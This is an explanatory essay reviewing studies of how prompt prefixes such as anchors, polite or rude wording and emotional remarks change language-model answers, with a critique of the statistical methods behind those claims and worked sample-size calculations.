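Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number seen earlier, called the anchor. It is among the most reliable findings about human judgement. Psychologists usually measure it with an index, the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor. If the index is 0.5, raising the anchor by 100 raises the typical estimate by 50.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) put the typical human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and found that most of the models it tested were at least as susceptible as people. The effect was milder in larger models and in reasoning models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, but the effects varied greatly in strength.

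In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) showed how much the result can depend on the design. Vaccaro combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen. The index ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1.

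A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring, even though most other versions of the experiment would not support that conclusion. Vaccaro uses this to illustrate the problem and doesn't claim that models show no anchoring. Each version used a single question, so an average over many questions could vary much less than the range suggests. The experiment didn't vary how much text came between the anchor and the estimate, so it doesn't measure how quickly any effect fades.

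### "Please" and "I order you"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether politeness improves a model's answers, as many users believe. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with the prefix "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question."

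They scored the results by three standards, counting a question as correct if the model answered it correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the two prefixes by any standard. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher after "Please" by the 51-run standard, but showed no significant difference by the other two.

The effects on single questions were much larger. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two prefixes on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues published only the 20 most extreme differences, which ranged from 22 to 63 points. If the prefixes had no effect and the runs were independent, the largest of 198 differences would typically be about 20 points. The smallest published differences could therefore be partly chance, but chance can't explain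 differences of 60 points.

A likely explanation is that, on some questions, two continuations have almost equal scores. The researchers set the temperature to 0, at which the model in principle always picks the highest-scoring token. A tiny change in the prompt can then switch the model from nearly always producing one continuation to nearly always producing the other. The new continuation is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the changes largely cancel in the average. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't show that a prefix has no influence on what the model writes.

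### Insults and emotional remarks

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 80.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly after very polite prefixes and 84.8% after very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" ChatGPT had generated both the questions and the answers used for scoring. Yin and colleagues (2024) had found that rude prompts often lowered accuracy, although GPT-4's scores, between 74% and 79%, showed no clear trend from the rudest prompt to the politest.

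*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the same kinds of prefix. The researchers gave 1,446 questions on six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, ten times for each tone. Tone made a significant difference only in some humanities subjects, where rudeness lowered accuracy in the GPT and Llama models. Most differences lost significance when the researchers pooled the subjects within each field.

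This contradicts the claim that rudeness generally helps, but it isn't a direct replication because it used a smaller GPT model. The few significant results also need caution, because three pairs of tones, six subjects and three models make 54 comparisons, and two or three of those would be significant by chance at the 5% level.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before questions from six collections. They tested six emotions and found mostly small changes in accuracy, with the largest variation on questions about social situations. On GSM8K, no remark changed any of four models' accuracy by more than 1.8 points. Rewording the question itself lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points.

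Moving the remark to the middle or end of a GSM8K question made little difference, but its effect was so small that any fading would be hard to detect. Strengthening the remark from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" also changed accuracy on medical questions only slightly. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) likewise found changes of less than 2% in every category of emotional addition it tested.

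Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. On five collections of questions, this matched or beat the average result of using one fixed emotion, which suggests that some of the effects on single questions are predictable. They didn't test whether the network does better than one that chooses among six unemotional remarks, so the result doesn't show that emotion is responsible.

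### Where the comparison with people fails

A spoken prime is gone once a participant has heard it, so any lasting effect depends on a change in the person. But a model's prefix normally stays in its context, where it can directly affect every later token. This is closer to giving the participant a card with the prime on it to look at before every word.

The two explanations of human priming, temporary activation and learning, don't fully apply to language models. A model's parameters don't change while it reads a prompt, so a prefix can have a lasting effect without the kind of learning Bock and Griffin proposed. As Sinclair and colleagues describe, Prasad and colleagues (2019) came closer to that kind of learning by briefly training a model on the primes before testing it. But their method measures the effect of training, not the effect of a prefix within one context. We can't predict how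 long a prefix will work from the 17-year persistence of picture priming or the rapid fading of semantic priming.

A researcher can also return a model to exactly the same state and try a different prefix before the same question. Bargh and colleagues couldn't do this with students, because a student who has unscrambled words about old age can't return to the state they were in before the test. For a fixed target sentence, the researcher can also read the model's probabilities directly, without sampling.

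This advantage depends on the model remaining available, and Vaccaro warns that companies may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Researchers also have to check the original materials. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), a partial repeat of an earlier study of coding prompts, dropped three of the original 221 tasks because their examples were incomplete or wrong.

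The third difference is that a behavioural prime was meant to work unnoticed, whereas many prefixes openly state what the model should do. Someone who replies in French after reading a request to do so is following an instruction. The failure of the professor experiment is no reason to doubt that such instructions work in people or in models.

The comparison with human priming is closer for prefixes that don't ask for anything, such as "Okay" or a remark about the user's mood. But researchers can sometimes trace the effects of these prefixes to associations in the training data, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues did for "Okay". They could not do the same for the supposed link between "bingo" and slow walking in people.

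### Where the warning from psychology still applies

The methods that produced false effects in psychology can also produce them in tests of language models. The most common is to try many prompts and report the one that worked. Suppose a developer tests 20 prefixes that have no effect, running each 100 times on tasks the model solves half the time. The best prefix would score about 59% on average, but only about 50% on new tasks.

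Luck of this size can't explain Olmo-3-7B's 36-point gain from "Okay", but it could easily explain a gain of a few points from a prefix that somebody picked after a long search and didn't retest on new problems.

Some claims also rest on very few models. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness in several languages, criticises an earlier report that polite prompts made a model's language 14.1% more sophisticated, a result from a single 82-million-parameter model released in 2019. Many of the small models in the opening-word experiments learned from DeepSeek-R1, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

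Many studies lack a neutral control sentence. In both politeness experiments with insults, the neutral condition was the question with no prefix, so any difference from it could come from adding a sentence, whatever its content. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem with control sentences of equal length. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) used a similar safeguard to test the popular idea of offering a model money, comparing offers of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 with "I won't tip by the way." Every version adds a sentence about tipping, and if the money itself mattered, larger offers should have a larger effect.

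Researchers can also choose how to score the runs, and that choice can change the result. When Meincke and colleagues removed a formatting instruction, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.6 points under the standard that required 100 correct runs out of 100. Under the standard that required 51, the difference was 1.5 points and not significant. Meincke and colleagues reported both results, but less careful researchers could have published only one and concluded either that formatting matters or that it doesn't.

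Vaccaro argues that researchers should register their model version, exact prompts and scoring rules in advance, and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Horton and colleagues (2023) had questioned whether this is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can try hundreds of versions without reporting them. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it usually shows only the final version. Vaccaro's argument is the stronger one for small effects, where the choice of prompt can easily change the results by more than the effect itself.

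### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose a prefix raises the rate of correct answers from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed with each prefix is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The result is about 1,560 runs per condition. For an effect half as large, 52.5% against 50%, it is about 6,300. If each chain of thought is 10,000 tokens long, the first experiment takes about 31 million tokens and the second about 125 million. This helps explain why studies of long reasoning often use small samples.

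The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs on one question aren't independent evidence about questions in general. Asking a single GPQA question 1,560 times with each prefix would measure the effect on that question very precisely. But based on Meincke and colleagues' results, that effect could be a 61-point advantage for one prefix or a 63-point advantage for the other, depending on the question.

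Let $Q$ be the number of questions and $m$ the number of runs per question with each prefix. The standard error of the average effect is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{Q} + \frac{2w}{Qm}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prefix's true effect across questions, and $w$ is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs per question shrink only the second term. With $\tau$ at 20 percentage points, $w$ at 0.15 and 50 questions, the standard error is 3.7 points with ten runs per question and 2.8 points with a thousand. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, which takes roughly 220 questions with ten runs each, or at least 125 questions, however many runs each gets.

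Dobariya and Kumar compared the accuracy of ten runs with each tone, all on the same 50 questions. Runs with the same tone had nearly identical results. After very polite prefixes, for example, accuracy was always between 80% and 82%, a range of one question. The test therefore gave a p-value that rounds to zero, although the whole 4-point difference is two questions out of 50.

When the results are counted by question, the clearest case is that two questions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, both would go the same way half the time. Any further changes in both directions would weaken the evidence further. The ten runs show that GPT-4o would probably do slightly better again on those 50 questions with the rude prefixes, but they provide almost no evidence about other questions. Cai and colleagues avoided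 this mistake by averaging the ten runs for each question before comparing questions.

The same limit applies to continuations sampled from one chain of thought. Even a hundred of them show only what tends to follow that particular text. Researchers need many problems, and several separate chains for each, to estimate the effect of the opening words.
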